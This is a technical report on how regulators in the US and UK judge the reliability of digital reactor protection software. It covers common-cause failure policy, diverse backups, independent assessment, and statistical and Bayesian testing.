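|---|---|
| Assess the plant's defence in depth and diversity | Reduce the depth of the assessment for less significant systems, but not replace it for a protection system |
| Analyse each common-cause failure with realistic assumptions | Replace this analysis or supplement it |
| Provide a diverse means when a safety function could be lost | Replace it, if the failure adds little risk or if other measures are adequate |
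| Provide independent displays and manual controls in the control room | Help to choose which functions they cover; a different arrangement must give a commensurate level of safety |
| Meet the separate regulations on manual controls | Nothing, without an exemption or an approved alternative |

The staff had opposed loosening point 4. Dorman argued that without independent controls, operators could not start critical functions by hand after a software failure. The commissioners nevertheless added the option of a different approach.

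To claim that a failure adds little risk, the applicant normally sets the failure's probability to 1 in the plant's risk model and calculates the change in risk. The failure counts as not risk significant if it raises the frequency of core damage by less than one in a million per year and the frequency of a large early release of radioactivity by less than one in ten million per year. It then needs no defence beyond standard design and verification. If either increase is larger, the applicant must either show that measures such as the watchdog timer are adequate or provide a diverse means.

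The new route is most useful for rare accidents and for functions that other equipment already covers. A function that is needed often can exceed the limit even with a good backup. Suppose a plant needs a pressure trip once a year, a relay backup fails once in 10,000 demands, and every missed trip damages the core. If we assume the software always fails, core damage would occur at 10⁻⁴ a year, a hundred times the limit. Now consider a function that the plant needs only after an accident expected once in 100,000 years, when other equipment would also prevent core damage 19 times out of 20. The same assumption would increase the core damage frequency by 10⁻⁵ × 1/20, or 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year, which is within the limit.

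Applicants cannot rely on a claim that their software is unlikely to fail. Dorman wrote that experience was insufficient to estimate how often digital common-cause failures occur, and that the staff would not approve safety cases for protection systems that use design techniques to justify a lower probability. Revision 9 gives reviewers some discretion to accept a conservative probability below 1, but the applicant must then show that the plant has adequate defence in depth at that value.

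### The industry's case against mandatory diversity

In *Digital Instrumentation and Control Common Cause Failure Policy Considerations*, Campbell (2022) presented the position of the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), which represents the American nuclear industry. He argued that the 1993 policy responded to concerns that the industry had little experience with digital equipment, few standards for it, and little guidance on developing software, and that other industries have since filled those gaps. He added that a second protection system needs its own equipment, engineering and maintenance, and that the expense discourages plants from replacing obsolete analogue systems with better digital ones. The NEI's *Guidance for Addressing Common Cause Failure* (2023) says that diverse systems also divert resources from work that matters more to safety.

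Campbell's best technical argument concerns requirements errors, which EPRI research he cites found to be the leading contributor to the plant events it studied. If engineers write the same wrong requirement into the main system and its backup, both will pass their tests but fail in use. The filter that discards fast pressure readings would cause this kind of failure if both systems used it. In trials Campbell describes, engineering teams applied hazard analysis methods such as STPA to system designs with undisclosed defects. They found errors that conventional diversity analysis had not dealt with effectively.

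He also reads the law differently from the staff. The relevant NRC design criterion requires design techniques "such as functional diversity" to the extent practical, and he thinks this wording permits other techniques too.

NEI's proposed alternative combines HAZCADS with a companion EPRI procedure for finding the causes of each unsafe action. The applicant sets a risk-reduction target, applies safeguards in proportion to it, and presents the results as a safety case. NEI claims that the process finds the most likely and credible common-cause failures.

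Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Campbell reports that one utility cut the reactor trips associated with its feedwater and turbine controls by between 74 and 95 per cent after switching to digital controls. Control systems run continuously, so many of their faults show up in daily use, whereas a fault in a protection system can go unnoticed until the system has to act. The trials of hazard analysis are more relevant, but they show only that a method can find defects the organisers already knew about, not how many others it would miss.

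The argument about requirements is sound, but it is at least as good a reason to choose a better kind of diversity as to require less diversity. A backup that also trips on high pressure may repeat the bad filter requirement. A backup that trips on low water level in the steam generators measures something else, so its designers have no reason to copy that requirement.

### Whether an analysis can be complete

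The NRC's *Response to Public Comments on Draft Standard Review Plan* says that diversity and defence in depth are necessary because nobody can ensure that a design is completely free of common-cause failures. An applicant who wants to reduce these measures must therefore give reviewers some other reason for confidence, such as evidence that the design is correct and complete.

In the draft of Revision 9, the staff asked for independent confirmation that a hazard analysis was "correct and complete". NEI objected that this standard was stricter than the one for the plant's accident analysis, which lists only a set of credible events severe enough to cover the other possible ones. In the final version, the staff dropped "independently" and asked for an analysis that is "sufficiently correct and complete", without defining "sufficiently".

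NEI's comparison is reasonable, but a set of hazards chosen as "bounding" gives less assurance about software than about a plant's physical behavior. One severe accident can stand in for many milder ones because a plant's response is generally milder when the pipe break is smaller or the pressure is lower. A program that handles the severe case, however, may still fail on a mild one.

NEI also objected to setting the probability of failure to 1, because plant risk models already contain conservative assumptions, notably about fire, and adding another could distort the result. It wanted the option of using a justified best estimate. The staff answered that current data and experience do not support such an estimate. The event records are consistent with the staff's answer, since they yield no failure rates.

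The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' letter *SECY-22-0076, "Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures"* (2022), took a position between the two. The committee found the risk-informed approach reasonable. It considered a sound architecture the main protection against common-cause failure: redundant, independent divisions, processing with predictable timing, defence in depth and diversity, and strict control of access. It added that operators need a manual way, independent of software, to shut down the reactor and start the safeguards, partly because a processor can lock up silently.

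The committee feared that the new wording of point 4 would displace the older discussion of hardwired controls, and asked the commissioners to reaffirm everything the proposal left unchanged. Veil's memorandum does so, but the example it gives is the provision that backup displays and controls do not have to be hardwired. A plant can therefore comply with point 4 by running the backups on different software, provided that the same fault is unlikely to affect both systems.

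### The American position in October 2026

Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed on 23 May 2025, required the NRC to finish a wholesale revision of its regulations and guidance within 18 months, by 23 November 2026. In mid-2026 the NRC proposed what it calls its most comprehensive update to power-plant licensing in decades. According to Power Magazine, the package contains 17 measures, including changes to quality assurance and risk-informed alternatives to long-standing prescriptive requirements.

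The order covers guidance as well as regulations, so it applies to the branch technical position. The proposal would also amend the part of the regulations that contains the design criterion on diversity. Neither fact shows that the treatment of common-cause failure will change. An applicant preparing a case now can work from the 2023 policy and Revision 9, but before committing to a design without a diverse backup, it should ask the NRC whether the final rules will change either one.

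### A second system without computers

British practice has favoured a simpler backup than American policy requires. In June 1989 a member of parliament asked whether it was wise to rely solely on computers to protect the planned reactors at Sizewell B and Hinkley Point C. The minister answered that each reactor would have a computer-based primary system to protect against all faults and a non-computerised secondary system to protect against "the less unlikely faults" (Hansard, 1989). By "faults" he meant dangerous events in the plant, not defects in software.

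The secondary system can be limited to the more frequent events because the rate of missed trips is the event's frequency multiplied by the primary system's probability of failing on demand. If that probability is 10⁻³, the primary system would miss a trip for a yearly event about once in a thousand years, which is far too often. For an event expected once in 10,000 years, it would miss a trip about once in ten million years, so a backup adds little. Leaving out the rare events also keeps the secondary system small. At Sizewell B, its logic consists of magnetic cores rather than processors.

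A plant can back up a versatile digital system, whose failure modes nobody can fully list, with a small hardwired one. The hardwired system does less, but an analyst can fill in its FMEA worksheet with some confidence that little is missing.

The same thinking changed the design of the EPR, a large French reactor. In November 2009 the British, French and Finnish regulators objected in a joint statement that the systems that run the plant day to day were too closely interconnected with those that protect it, so one failure might affect both. For the British version, EDF and Areva, the reactor's designers, agreed to add a hardwired backup called the Non-Computerised Safety System. The British regulator examined the details of this backup during its staged assessment. Finland's EPR at Olkiluoto also has a hardwired backup.

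A hardwired backup has some of the weaknesses that Campbell describes. Designers may base its setpoints on the same accident calculations they used for the primary system, and the same technicians may calibrate both. Maintaining the backup also costs money, and few companies still make the parts. But it removes software faults as a reason for the two systems to fail together, which a second computer system can do only in part.

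### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

In the American analysis, the analyst may assume that a diverse block works when its neighbour has failed. This simplification would be safe if diverse systems failed independently. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who later developed STPA, tested whether diverse software does fail independently.

Students at two American universities, working separately from the same specification, wrote 27 programs. Each program had to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson accepted each version only after it passed 200 test cases. They then ran all 27 on a million randomly generated inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program.

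Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when independent failures would have produced only about 126 such inputs. On two of the 1,255, eight programs failed. Different programmers had evidently found the same parts of the problem difficult and made mistakes there, although not always the same mistakes.

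The published counts also show how much a second program would have helped. The figures below are averages over all the programs and all possible pairs.

| | Failures per million inputs |
|---|---|
| One program | 702 |
| Two programs together, as observed | 13 |
| Two programs together, if independent | 0.4 |

Adding a second program cut failures by a factor of about 54, so diversity was worthwhile. But pairs of programs failed together about 36 times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. An assessor who multiplied the two failure rates would have greatly underestimated how often both programs fail together.

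The experiment establishes that separate development does not by itself make failures independent, so an applicant who claims independence has to argue for it. It doesn't give a correction factor for nuclear plants, because its programmers were students who all worked from one specification, and every version was software. Relays that respond to a different measurement have much less in common with a computer-based trip and should share fewer failures with it, but the people who design them may misunderstand the accident in the same way as the software's designers.

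### Why one in ten million is not available

Multiplying Sizewell B's two requirements, 10⁻³ for the primary system and 10⁻⁴ for the secondary, gives one failure in ten million demands, but this figure is correct only if the secondary system is as reliable when the primary has failed as it is at other times. The probability that both systems fail is the primary system's failure probability multiplied by the probability that the secondary fails given that the primary has failed.

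| How often the secondary fails when the primary has failed | How often both fail |
|---|---|
| 1 time in 10,000 | 1 demand in 10 million |
| 1 time in 400 | 1 demand in 400,000 |
| 1 time in 100 | 1 demand in 100,000 |
| 1 time in 10 | 1 demand in 10,000 |

The last row is the worst possible case. There, every failure of the secondary system coincides with a failure of the primary.

A modest overlap is enough to reach the second row. Suppose one demand in a hundred is awkward, perhaps because pressure rises in an unusual way, and half of each system's failures happen on those demands. The primary system then fails on 5 per cent of the awkward demands and the secondary on 0.5 per cent. Even if the two systems fail independently of each other on the awkward demands, both fail on 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.005 of all demands, or 2.5 in a million. That is 25 times the figure obtained by multiplying their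 overall failure rates, though each system still meets its own target exactly.

Testing could not settle the matter, because it would take about ten million realistic demands for the primary system to fail 10,000 times, which is just enough to expect the secondary to fail in one of those cases. The demands would also have to include the awkward ones, which designers and testers are most likely to have overlooked.

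An assessor can make more progress by listing what the two systems share, such as sensors, setpoint calculations, maintenance staff, power supplies and the control rods. Each shared item limits the reliability that can be claimed for the pair. If there is a one in 100,000 chance that a wrong calculation has made both setpoints wrong for a given demand, the pair's chance of failing on that demand is at least one in 100,000, however reliable each system is otherwise.

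The software still needs to be justified even with a backup. At Sizewell B, the secondary system covers only the more frequent events, so automatic protection against the rarer ones depends on the primary system alone.

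## Judging how the software was built and checked

Regulators judge the software itself by how its developers worked and by what other engineers found when they examined it. In Britain, ONR calls these two kinds of evidence production excellence and independent confidence building.

### The British two-part test

Production excellence is evidence of good work at every stage, from the first specification to the commissioned system. ONR expects the supplier to follow current standards for safety software and justify each departure from them, to run a modern quality management system, and to test every function. Before installation, people who did not specify or design the system must check it. People who did not specify, design or manufacture it must devise the on-site tests.

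For the highest class of system, the factory tests should run every line of code at least once and cover the branches where the program makes a choice and the resulting paths. The complete system then runs on site for an extended period, such as 12 months for a reactor protection system, using real plant signals as far as practicable.

ONR checks some of the development process by inspection. The company building Hinkley Point C in Somerset changed the software tool that turns the protection system's requirements into logic. ONR agreed to the change in 2021 after a series of meetings, and in October 2022 it inspected how engineers were using the new tool. The inspector found qualified staff and repeatable procedures, and took no formal action. The inspection covered licence conditions on competence, documents and management systems, so it gives stronger evidence about how the software was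 developed than about the software itself.

Independent confidence building begins after the supplier has finished its own checks. A team independent of the supplier analyses the final program, reviews how the supplier designed and produced it, and assesses the whole test programme. The analysis includes static analysis, which examines the code without running it. The team may also run statistical tests. If the team joined earlier, the supplier could rely on it to help find faults, and the number of faults it found would be weaker evidence of the supplier's own standards.

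When production excellence falls short, ONR allows compensating activities, but each must address a specific weakness. If design documents do not show which requirement each part of the program satisfies, the manufacturer may be able to improve the documents. If a manufacturer has no formal staff training programme, a review of its engineers' qualifications may be enough.

An applicant cannot count the same work twice. If it uses static analysis to make up for weak checking by the supplier, the independent team must do its static analysis differently, for example with another tool. Suppose each tool misses one fault in ten. If their misses are independent, using both would leave about one fault in a hundred, while running the first tool again would still leave one in ten.

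The independent team's findings are also relevant to the first part of the test. Suppose the team catches 80 per cent of the faults that reach it, and finds eight. Two more probably remain after those eight are corrected. ONR therefore has good reason to require more than correction when the team finds a significant number of faults. The licensee must also re-examine the production process for similar errors elsewhere, then repeat enough of the independent checks to show that the corrected system is sound. ONR may expect less of one part if the evidence for the other is strong, but both parts must be sound.

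### The common position and American practice

In the 2026 revision of its common position, the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software asks for evidence about the product, the development process the supplier actually followed, and the competence of the staff. Operating experience may support the case for software that already exists. The British test instead sorts evidence mainly by who produced it, so static analyses by the supplier and by the independent team fall into different parts of the test, although both are evidence about the product.

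The Task Force uses "shall" for requirements on which its members agree unanimously, and "should" for practices that most of them support but do not all apply. Meeting every "shall" may not be enough. The document is not a standard or regulation, so an applicant must still meet its own country's rules. ONR notes that western European regulators' shared safety levels require experts independent of the designers and suppliers to assess a computer-based protection system. If the applicant cannot show the necessary integrity with high confidence, it must provide a diverse means of protection.

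American practice relies more on standards and documents. The applicant follows industry standards that the NRC has endorsed, and keeps plans, specifications, test reports and verification records for each stage of the software's life cycle. NRC staff review these documents and audit a sample, for instance by tracing one safety function from its requirement through the design and code to its tests. The supplier's verifiers must be independent of its designers, but the NRC does not generally expect a team from outside the supplier to do its own analysis of the finished program, as British regulators do.

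An audit of this kind can show that a requirement was lost between two documents, or that nobody carried out a planned test. It is less likely to reveal a mistake that the designers and verifiers both made. The specialists the NRC consulted in 2010 also thought an audit alone was not enough.

### Sizewell B's primary protection system

Britain developed its approach at Sizewell B, whose primary protection system contained about 100,000 lines of code and roughly as much configuration data. Littlewood and colleagues compare this with a modern novel, which has about 10,000 lines and is written in a language that people understand naturally. The engineers wrote the requirements as a structured set of English documents and added logic diagrams to define the functions unambiguously.

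On 22 October 1991 an energy minister told the UK Parliament that the inspectorate would not consent to the software's operation until Nuclear Electric, the plant's operator, had made an acceptable safety case. The inspectorate wanted a robust demonstration of excellent production, an independent assessment of the design, and comprehensive testing from prototype to production.

Littlewood and colleagues set out what the inspectorate typically looked for under these headings:

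- compliance with international standards, in particular IEC 880, the standard for software in nuclear safety systems;
- a quality assurance programme;
- correct requirements, with every design feature traceable to one of them;
- independent verification, and commissioning tests of the system as part of the plant;
- sound arrangements for changing the software and hardware later;
- an independent assessment of the final product, using manual and automated analysis and realistic test signals.

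They call this a heavy burden, and Nuclear Electric's spending supports this. Its independent assessment took about as much effort as the supplier had put into developing the system. In British defence projects of the time, independent assessment might cost only a few per cent of the development budget.

*The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System Software* (Ward, 1993) describes the static analysis that formed part of this work. The analysis was retrospective because the code already existed. Ward's references include the manual for MALPAS, a tool that mathematically derives what a piece of code does.

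A compiler translates the source code that programmers write into machine code, which at Sizewell B was stored in memory chips called PROMs. A compiler error would therefore reach all four divisions even if the source code were perfect. At a workshop in Prague in April 1992, D. J. Pavey and L. A. Winsborrow of Nuclear Electric presented a way to demonstrate that the source code and the chips' contents were equivalent. ONR now expects a check of this kind for every system in its highest class. One way is to convert the machine code back into a readable form and then prove mathematically that it does the same thing as the source code.

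Each of these checks exposes a different kind of anomaly. The description of MALPAS comes from AREVA NP & EDF's *I&C tools, development process and substantiation* (2012), part of the safety report for the British EPR. The examples are illustrations, not findings from Sizewell B.

| Check | Kind of anomaly | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity check | The code uses a feature of the programming language where it is not valid | A routine looks up the tenth entry in a table of nine |
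| Semantic analysis | The code does something other than its specification | The program trips above the setpoint, but the specification says at or above it |
| Compliance analysis | The analyst cannot prove a property that the code should have | A trip signal might clear before the breakers open |
| Comparison with the memory chips | The installed program differs from the source code | The compiler drops an instruction, or a technician installs an old version |

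The anomalies found at Sizewell B are harder to judge from the public accounts. Littlewood and colleagues cite data from the project as evidence that expert scrutiny can be very effective at finding faults in code, but they give no numbers. They also recommended that the organisations involved record their experience in as much detail as possible while memories were fresh. A count of anomalies would not be enough by itself, because it would include misleading comments in the code, which have no effect on the reactor trip, along with any wrong comparison that could disable it.

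The reliability claimed for the system was lower than earlier British practice would have allowed. The industry limited claims for redundant systems without diversity to 10⁻⁵ failures per demand. In 1991 the inspectorate judged that software could support a claim of about 10⁻⁴ if it met all the published requirements, but that nobody could practicably demonstrate 10⁻⁵. Mathematical proof techniques might have helped, but they were not yet strong enough for industrial use. The safety case eventually needed only 10⁻³ from the primary system.

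The lower figure left a margin for error. Because judgements about software are uncertain, the inspectorate wanted evidence of higher reliability than the plant strictly needed. If the evidence was meant to show a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ and turned out to be ten times too optimistic, the system would still meet its requirement. Redundancy elsewhere in the plant made this possible, since the overall risk changed little over a range of failure probabilities for the primary system.

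AREVA NP and EDF planned a similar examination for the British EPR in 2012. Engineers would assemble the protection software from tested blocks on a diagram, and a tool would generate the code. This leaves fewer chances for typing and coding errors but makes the tool's correctness more important. Independent companies would then apply MALPAS and validate the compiler, and a "sentencing board" would decide how serious each finding was and what to do about it. For a system one class lower, AREVA NP and EDF estimated that analysing all the software would take many tens of person-years. They judged this not reasonably practicable and proposed to examine selected parts and run 500 tests instead.

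### Bought-in devices with closed code

The Sizewell B assessors had the source code, but a plant also buys many small devices whose code belongs to the manufacturer. These "smart devices" include sensors, relays and valve controllers with built-in processors. The buyer can adjust their settings but cannot change what they do. For the British EPR, the designers would use a device without software whenever one could do the same job as reliably.

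ONR applies the two-part test to smart devices too. Few manufacturers follow nuclear standards for a product they sell to all industries, so British licensees usually compare the manufacturer's work with IEC 61508, a general industrial standard. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each requiring more rigorous techniques than the one below. Level 1 corresponds to a probability of failure on demand between 10⁻¹ and 10⁻², and the range falls by a factor of ten with each higher level.

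| Class of device | Level for judging the manufacturer's process | What happens about the source code |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (lowest) | SIL 1 | The licensee tries to obtain it; if it cannot, it needs a wider range of other checks, such as extra testing |
| 2 | SIL 2 | ONR expects analysis of the code; if every reasonable attempt to obtain it fails, statistical testing may be appropriate |
| 1 (highest) | SIL 3 | ONR expects analysis of the code as well as statistical testing |

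AREVA NP and EDF required access to the code of any smart device in their highest class, and would not claim a reliability better than 10⁻³ for such a device.

Testing a closed device can uncover behaviour that its documents leave out. *Black Box Testing for Functional Safety* (Kuball, 2024) describes several cases from EDF Energy's British plants. In one, a detector had to raise an alarm when the strain in a component changed by more than 60 units in seven seconds. In tests with randomly varied signals, it missed some changes just beyond the limit because an undocumented feature rounded the time setting down to a multiple of five seconds.

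This could block an alarm. If strain rises by 9 units a second, it rises by 63 in seven seconds, which should trigger the alarm, but by only 45 in five seconds. A detector that measures over five seconds but still requires a rise of 60 units will not trigger the alarm. The engineers changed the settings to allow for the rounding, and a new set of tests produced no failures.

In another case, engineers replaced an obsolete controller that vented pressure from a steam generator. They compared the new controller with the old one and with a model, and found that they had configured the new one wrongly because they lacked information about its internal calculations. A test programme on motor protection relays cost about £50,000 to £70,000 and took around two years, partly because of the pandemic.

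### What a safety-integrity certificate proves

Manufacturers often offer a certificate stating that a device meets a particular SIL. A sound certificate shows that an outside body assessed the device and its development and found that they met the standard. This can save a licensee a good deal of work, but it does not show that anyone measured the device's failure rate. A device with a SIL 2 certificate may have a failure rate above or below the SIL 2 range.

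The certificate may also not cover how a plant intends to use the device. The strain detector already had an acceptable qualification when the tests revealed the rounding. It worked in a chain with a separate alarm unit, and the levels originally set for the two devices were too low to support a claim of 10⁻² for the chain. If a failure of either device can prevent an alarm and each fails once in a hundred demands, the chain may fail almost twice in a hundred.

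ONR accepts certification only as one possible piece of independent evidence, and wants to see the evidence behind it. For devices with the lowest reliability claims, published findings from an accredited test house may be enough to support the production excellence part. Even then, the licensee must check what standard the test house used, what limits it placed on the device's use, and whether its findings apply to the intended job. The licensee must repeat these checks for each new version of the software.

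Littlewood and colleagues were more sceptical in 1998. They judged that the standards of the time were technically inadequate as a basis for certification, and that conformance alone could not confirm that a system was fit for its purpose. Their judgement predates the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 that AREVA NP and EDF adopted, so it does not settle the worth of a recent certificate. But their wider doubt about standards was about missing evidence, which a better-written standard would not supply.

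### From good process to few failures

Regulators want evidence about process because they expect careful work to produce reliable software. It is reasonable to think that more checking removes more faults, but nobody has measured how much the failure rate falls when developers move from one level of a standard to the next. Littlewood and colleagues point out that relaxing a standard's demands for less critical software generally has an unpredictable effect on that software's reliability.

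ONR's guide pairs each class of system with a SIL and a range of failure probabilities. The pairing is a convention about what evidence to expect for a given claim, and it doesn't show that the techniques for each level achieve those probabilities. To test whether they do, researchers would need many programs built to each level and a record of how often they failed. A program that fails once in 10,000 demands would need about 10,000 demands, on average, to show one failure, and a reactor protection system meets far fewer in its life.

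Even a count of the remaining faults would not give the failure rate, because 50 faults that only impossible inputs can trigger will never cause a failure, while one fault in the handling of an ordinary turbine trip may cause one within a year. A good development process also offers limited protection against a wrong requirement, since the developers may implement and verify it perfectly.

The American aircraft industry faces the same difficulty with a much stricter target, 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. Littlewood and colleagues report that manufacturers first cite sound engineering and good process to justify the claim that a system meets the target, and calculate a failure rate only after a large fleet has flown for years. The record of past aircraft is encouraging, but it is weak evidence for a new system because the new system will have unique features and may come from a changed process.

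A more promising use of process evidence is to support the belief that the software has no serious fault at all. For the pressure trip, a serious fault would be one that could block a needed trip. An assessor may find it easier to defend 80 per cent confidence that the program has no such fault than a direct claim of one failure in 10,000 demands. Mathematical analysis is especially relevant because it can show that certain kinds of fault are absent, whereas a standard only describes how people should work.

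Independent examination can strengthen this belief. If the assessor initially thinks the program is as likely as not to have a serious fault, and the examiners find none, how much the belief strengthens depends on how good the examiners are at finding faults.

| Chance that the examiners would have found a serious fault | Confidence that there is none |
|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 56 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 83 per cent |

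If the examiners repeat the supplier's methods, they will probably miss what the supplier missed, so a clean result from them adds little assurance. This is the strongest practical argument for making the two parts of the British test independent.

This confidence can be used to calculate the chance of a missed trip, which is the chance that a serious fault exists multiplied by the chance that a demand triggers it if it does. With 83 per cent confidence that there is no such fault, the chance that one exists is 0.17. If other evidence showed that any remaining fault would block at most one trip in 1,000, the chance of a missed trip on the next demand would be at most 0.17 × 0.001, or 1.7 in 10,000.

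Critics of process evidence can fairly object that the 83 per cent is still a judgement, because it depends on the assessor's starting opinion and on an estimate of how many faults the examiners would catch. Planting known faults in a copy of the program would give some idea of their catch rate, but examiners may find planted faults more easily than real ones. An applicant that uses this argument should therefore state both numbers, explain what supports them, and show how far the final figure would change if they were too optimistic. At 56 per cent confidence, for example, the result above rises from 1.7 to 4.4 in 10,000. The limit of one blocked trip in 1,000, which the calculation also uses, has to come from tests or service records.

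## Estimating reliability from tests and service records

The most direct way to find out how often a program fails is to give it many realistic demands and count the failures. In statistical testing, engineers draw these demands at random, in the proportions the plant would produce, rather than choosing inputs they expect to be difficult, as they do in ordinary testing. The share that fail is then an estimate of the share that would fail in service.

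### How many demands a claim needs

Suppose the software's probability of failure on demand is p. It then handles one demand correctly with probability 1 − p. If the outcomes of different demands are independent, it handles two correctly with probability (1 − p)² and n correctly with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

A program that fails on average once in 1,000 demands has about a 37 per cent chance of passing 1,000 tests, so passing them all is weak evidence that a program is more reliable than that. To be 99 per cent confident that a program's probability of failure per demand is below a limit p, engineers need enough tests that a program exactly at the limit would have only a 1 per cent chance of passing them all. They find the number of tests, n, by solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.01, which gives roughly 4.6/p. The last column below assumes one test rig and ten minutes per test.

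| Claimed probability of failure on demand | Failure-free demands for 99 per cent confidence | Time on one rig |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 459 | 3 days |
| 10⁻³ | 4,603 | 32 days |
| 10⁻⁴ | 46,050 | 320 days |
| 10⁻⁵ | 460,515 | 9 years |
| 10⁻⁶ | about 4.6 million | 88 years |

To have a good chance of passing, a supplier needs software that fails much less often than the limit allows. A program that fails once in 2,000 demands meets a 10⁻³ requirement, but it has only a 10 per cent chance of passing all 4,603 tests. One that fails once in 10,000 demands has a 63 per cent chance.

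The confidence level matters as much as the claim. A study by the ATLAS Consortium for ONR quotes the regulator's guidance, which suggests 99 per cent confidence for the safety case but accepts 50 per cent for the plant's risk model, where most other figures are best estimates. At 50 per cent, about 7,000 tests are enough for 10⁻⁴. The consortium also calculates that the 46,000 tests needed to support 10⁻⁴ at 99 per cent would support 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ at 50 per cent. A reader who sees only the 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ figure could therefore think the software much better proven than it is.

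A claim supported with 99 per cent confidence can have a much lower than 99 per cent chance of being true. Suppose 990 of 1,000 programs fail on average once in 1,000 demands, and the other ten fail once in 100,000. After 4,603 tests each, about ten of the poor programs and nine or ten of the good ones would have clean records. An assessor who picked a program with a clean record would therefore have only about an even chance of getting a good one. The conclusions an assessor can draw from the tests depend partly on what the assessor had reason to believe about the program beforehand.

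### Building a realistic test

For the high-pressure trip, the engineers first write an operational profile, which lists the events that raise the pressure, such as a turbine trip or a loss of feedwater, and how often each occurs. For each test they pick an event at random according to those frequencies, then vary details such as the reactor's power, the starting pressure and the speed of the rise. A plant simulation turns these choices into a sequence of sensor readings, which the rig feeds to the protection system.

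Defining the operational profile usually takes more work than the statistics. When EDF Energy tested relays that protect the motors of gas circulators, its engineers defined four plant situations, including start-up and normal operation. In each situation they gave four protection functions equal weight, as Kuball shows. Equal weights are reasonable when nobody knows the true proportions, but the reliability estimate depends on that choice.

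Rare events need their own tests. If pipe breaks make up one demand in 1,000, a run of 4,603 random tests will include only about five. Even if the system passed all five, its failure rate on pipe breaks could still be as high as 45 in 100, at 95 per cent confidence. The overall claim of 10⁻³ could still be sound, because pipe breaks make up so few of the demands. At Sizewell B, however, the computers handle the rare events without an automatic backup, so a good average over all demands would not be enough. An applicant can address this by running a separate set of random tests for each important kind of event.

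Every test also needs a reliable way to judge the result, which testers call an oracle. For the pressure trip, it might be a rule that the breakers must open within a set time of the true pressure crossing the setpoint. For a more complicated controller there may be no simple rule, so engineers compare its output with that of a model or an older device, as EDF Energy did with its steam-pressure controller. If the oracle and the software are based on the same misunderstanding of the requirements, wrong outputs will pass the test.

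Between tests, the rig must return the system to a suitable starting state. Otherwise a value corrupted by one demand could affect the next, and the outcomes would not be independent. But restarting the computer before every test can hide faults. Real demands arrive after the system has been running for months, perhaps in the middle of a self-test, and a counter that overflows after 40 days will never overflow on a rig that restarts every ten minutes. The starting state should therefore vary as it would in the plant. EDF Energy's engineers inserted a disturbance, such as a broken wire or a loss of power, in about a tenth of their more than 3,000 tests on the strain detector.

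### Dungeness B and Hinkley Point C

The replacement for the obsolete Data Processing System at Dungeness B, a nuclear station in Kent, contained a large amount of software. Gough and Kuball (2014), in *Application of Statistical Testing to the Data Processing and Control System*, describe how EDF Energy tested the parts more important to safety to support a claim that the probability of failure on demand was below 10⁻². The system passed all 395 tests. A program that failed once in 100 demands would pass them all with probability 0.99³⁹⁵, or about 1.9 per cent, which gives the 98 per cent confidence that Gough and Kuball report.

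The claim was modest, yet the engineers had to develop many supporting tools and procedures to run the tests. A single failure among the 395 tests would have lowered confidence in the 10⁻² figure to about 91 per cent, even if everyone had agreed on how to count that failure.

For the protection system at Hinkley Point C, EDF planned in 2017 to run 50,000 tests on the final software release and to claim 99 per cent confidence, according to the University of Bristol's *Statistical testing validates new protection software for nuclear power stations*. If the software passed every test, the results would support a probability of failure per demand of about 9 × 10⁻⁵, just enough to claim ONR's limit of 10⁻⁴. Hitachi and Westinghouse drew up similar plans for their British designs.

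Researchers at the University of Bristol ran statistical tests on turret-control software that had already been through standard industrial testing. They found every fault that the standard techniques had found, and some new ones. Random demands can therefore expose faults as well as measure reliability, although one program is too little evidence to judge how often they will do better than tests chosen by an expert. The university wrote its account for a national assessment of research, and its researchers had developed much of the method, so it had an interest in showing success.

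### Adding what the assessor already believes

Bayesian inference combines test results with earlier evidence, such as records of how engineers built and checked the software. It usually requires a prior distribution, which gives a probability to every possible value of p before the tests. Few assessors could defend one in such detail. In conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, the assessor states only the few beliefs they can justify. They then use the least favourable result that any prior distribution consistent with those beliefs could give.

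*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) works through an example in which a plant needs a probability of failure no higher than 10⁻⁴. The developers aimed for 10⁻⁵, and the development evidence makes the assessor 75 per cent confident that they achieved it. She does not specify how the rest of her belief is distributed.

The least favourable way to fill in the gaps has two parts. If the developers did reach their target, they only just reached it, so the software is as likely to fail a test as her statement allows. If they missed it, the software is only just worse than 10⁻⁴, which is bad enough to make the claim false but good enough to pass a great many tests. After n failure-free demands, her confidence in the claim is at least

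0.75 × (1 − 10⁻⁵)ⁿ / [0.75 × (1 − 10⁻⁵)ⁿ + 0.25 × (1 − 10⁻⁴)ⁿ].

After 10,000 demands, the probability that the claim is true, given her starting belief, is 88 per cent. It reaches 99 per cent after about 38,850 demands, compared with 46,050 in the classical calculation, although the classical figure is not a probability of this kind. This method does not always require fewer tests. If she had been only 50 per cent confident at the start, she would have needed about 51,050.

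The evidence might instead support 75 per cent confidence that the software has no fault that could block a trip. A program with no such fault is certain to pass every test, so (1 − 10⁻⁵)ⁿ in the formula becomes 1, and the assessor reaches 99 per cent confidence after about 34,960 demands. This belief is harder to justify than a belief that the probability of failure per demand is 10⁻⁵, because one undiscovered fault makes it false. It is most plausible for a small program whose code independent analysts have examined mathematically.

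Saving about 3,900 tests is useful but modest. A belief that the software has no faults helps much more when the assessor is not sure that the tests are independent.

### Doubts about independence

Both calculations treat each test as independent evidence. But the test generator might keep producing easy demands, or the oracle might record failures as successes. Either fault could allow unreliable software to produce thousands of clean results.

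Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, include this doubt in the calculation by adding a second unknown quantity, the probability that one failure is followed by another. In the extreme case, where every failure is followed by another, the software either fails every test or passes every test. A program with a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ then passes the whole series with probability 0.9999, however long it is, so 50,000 passed tests provide no more evidence than one.

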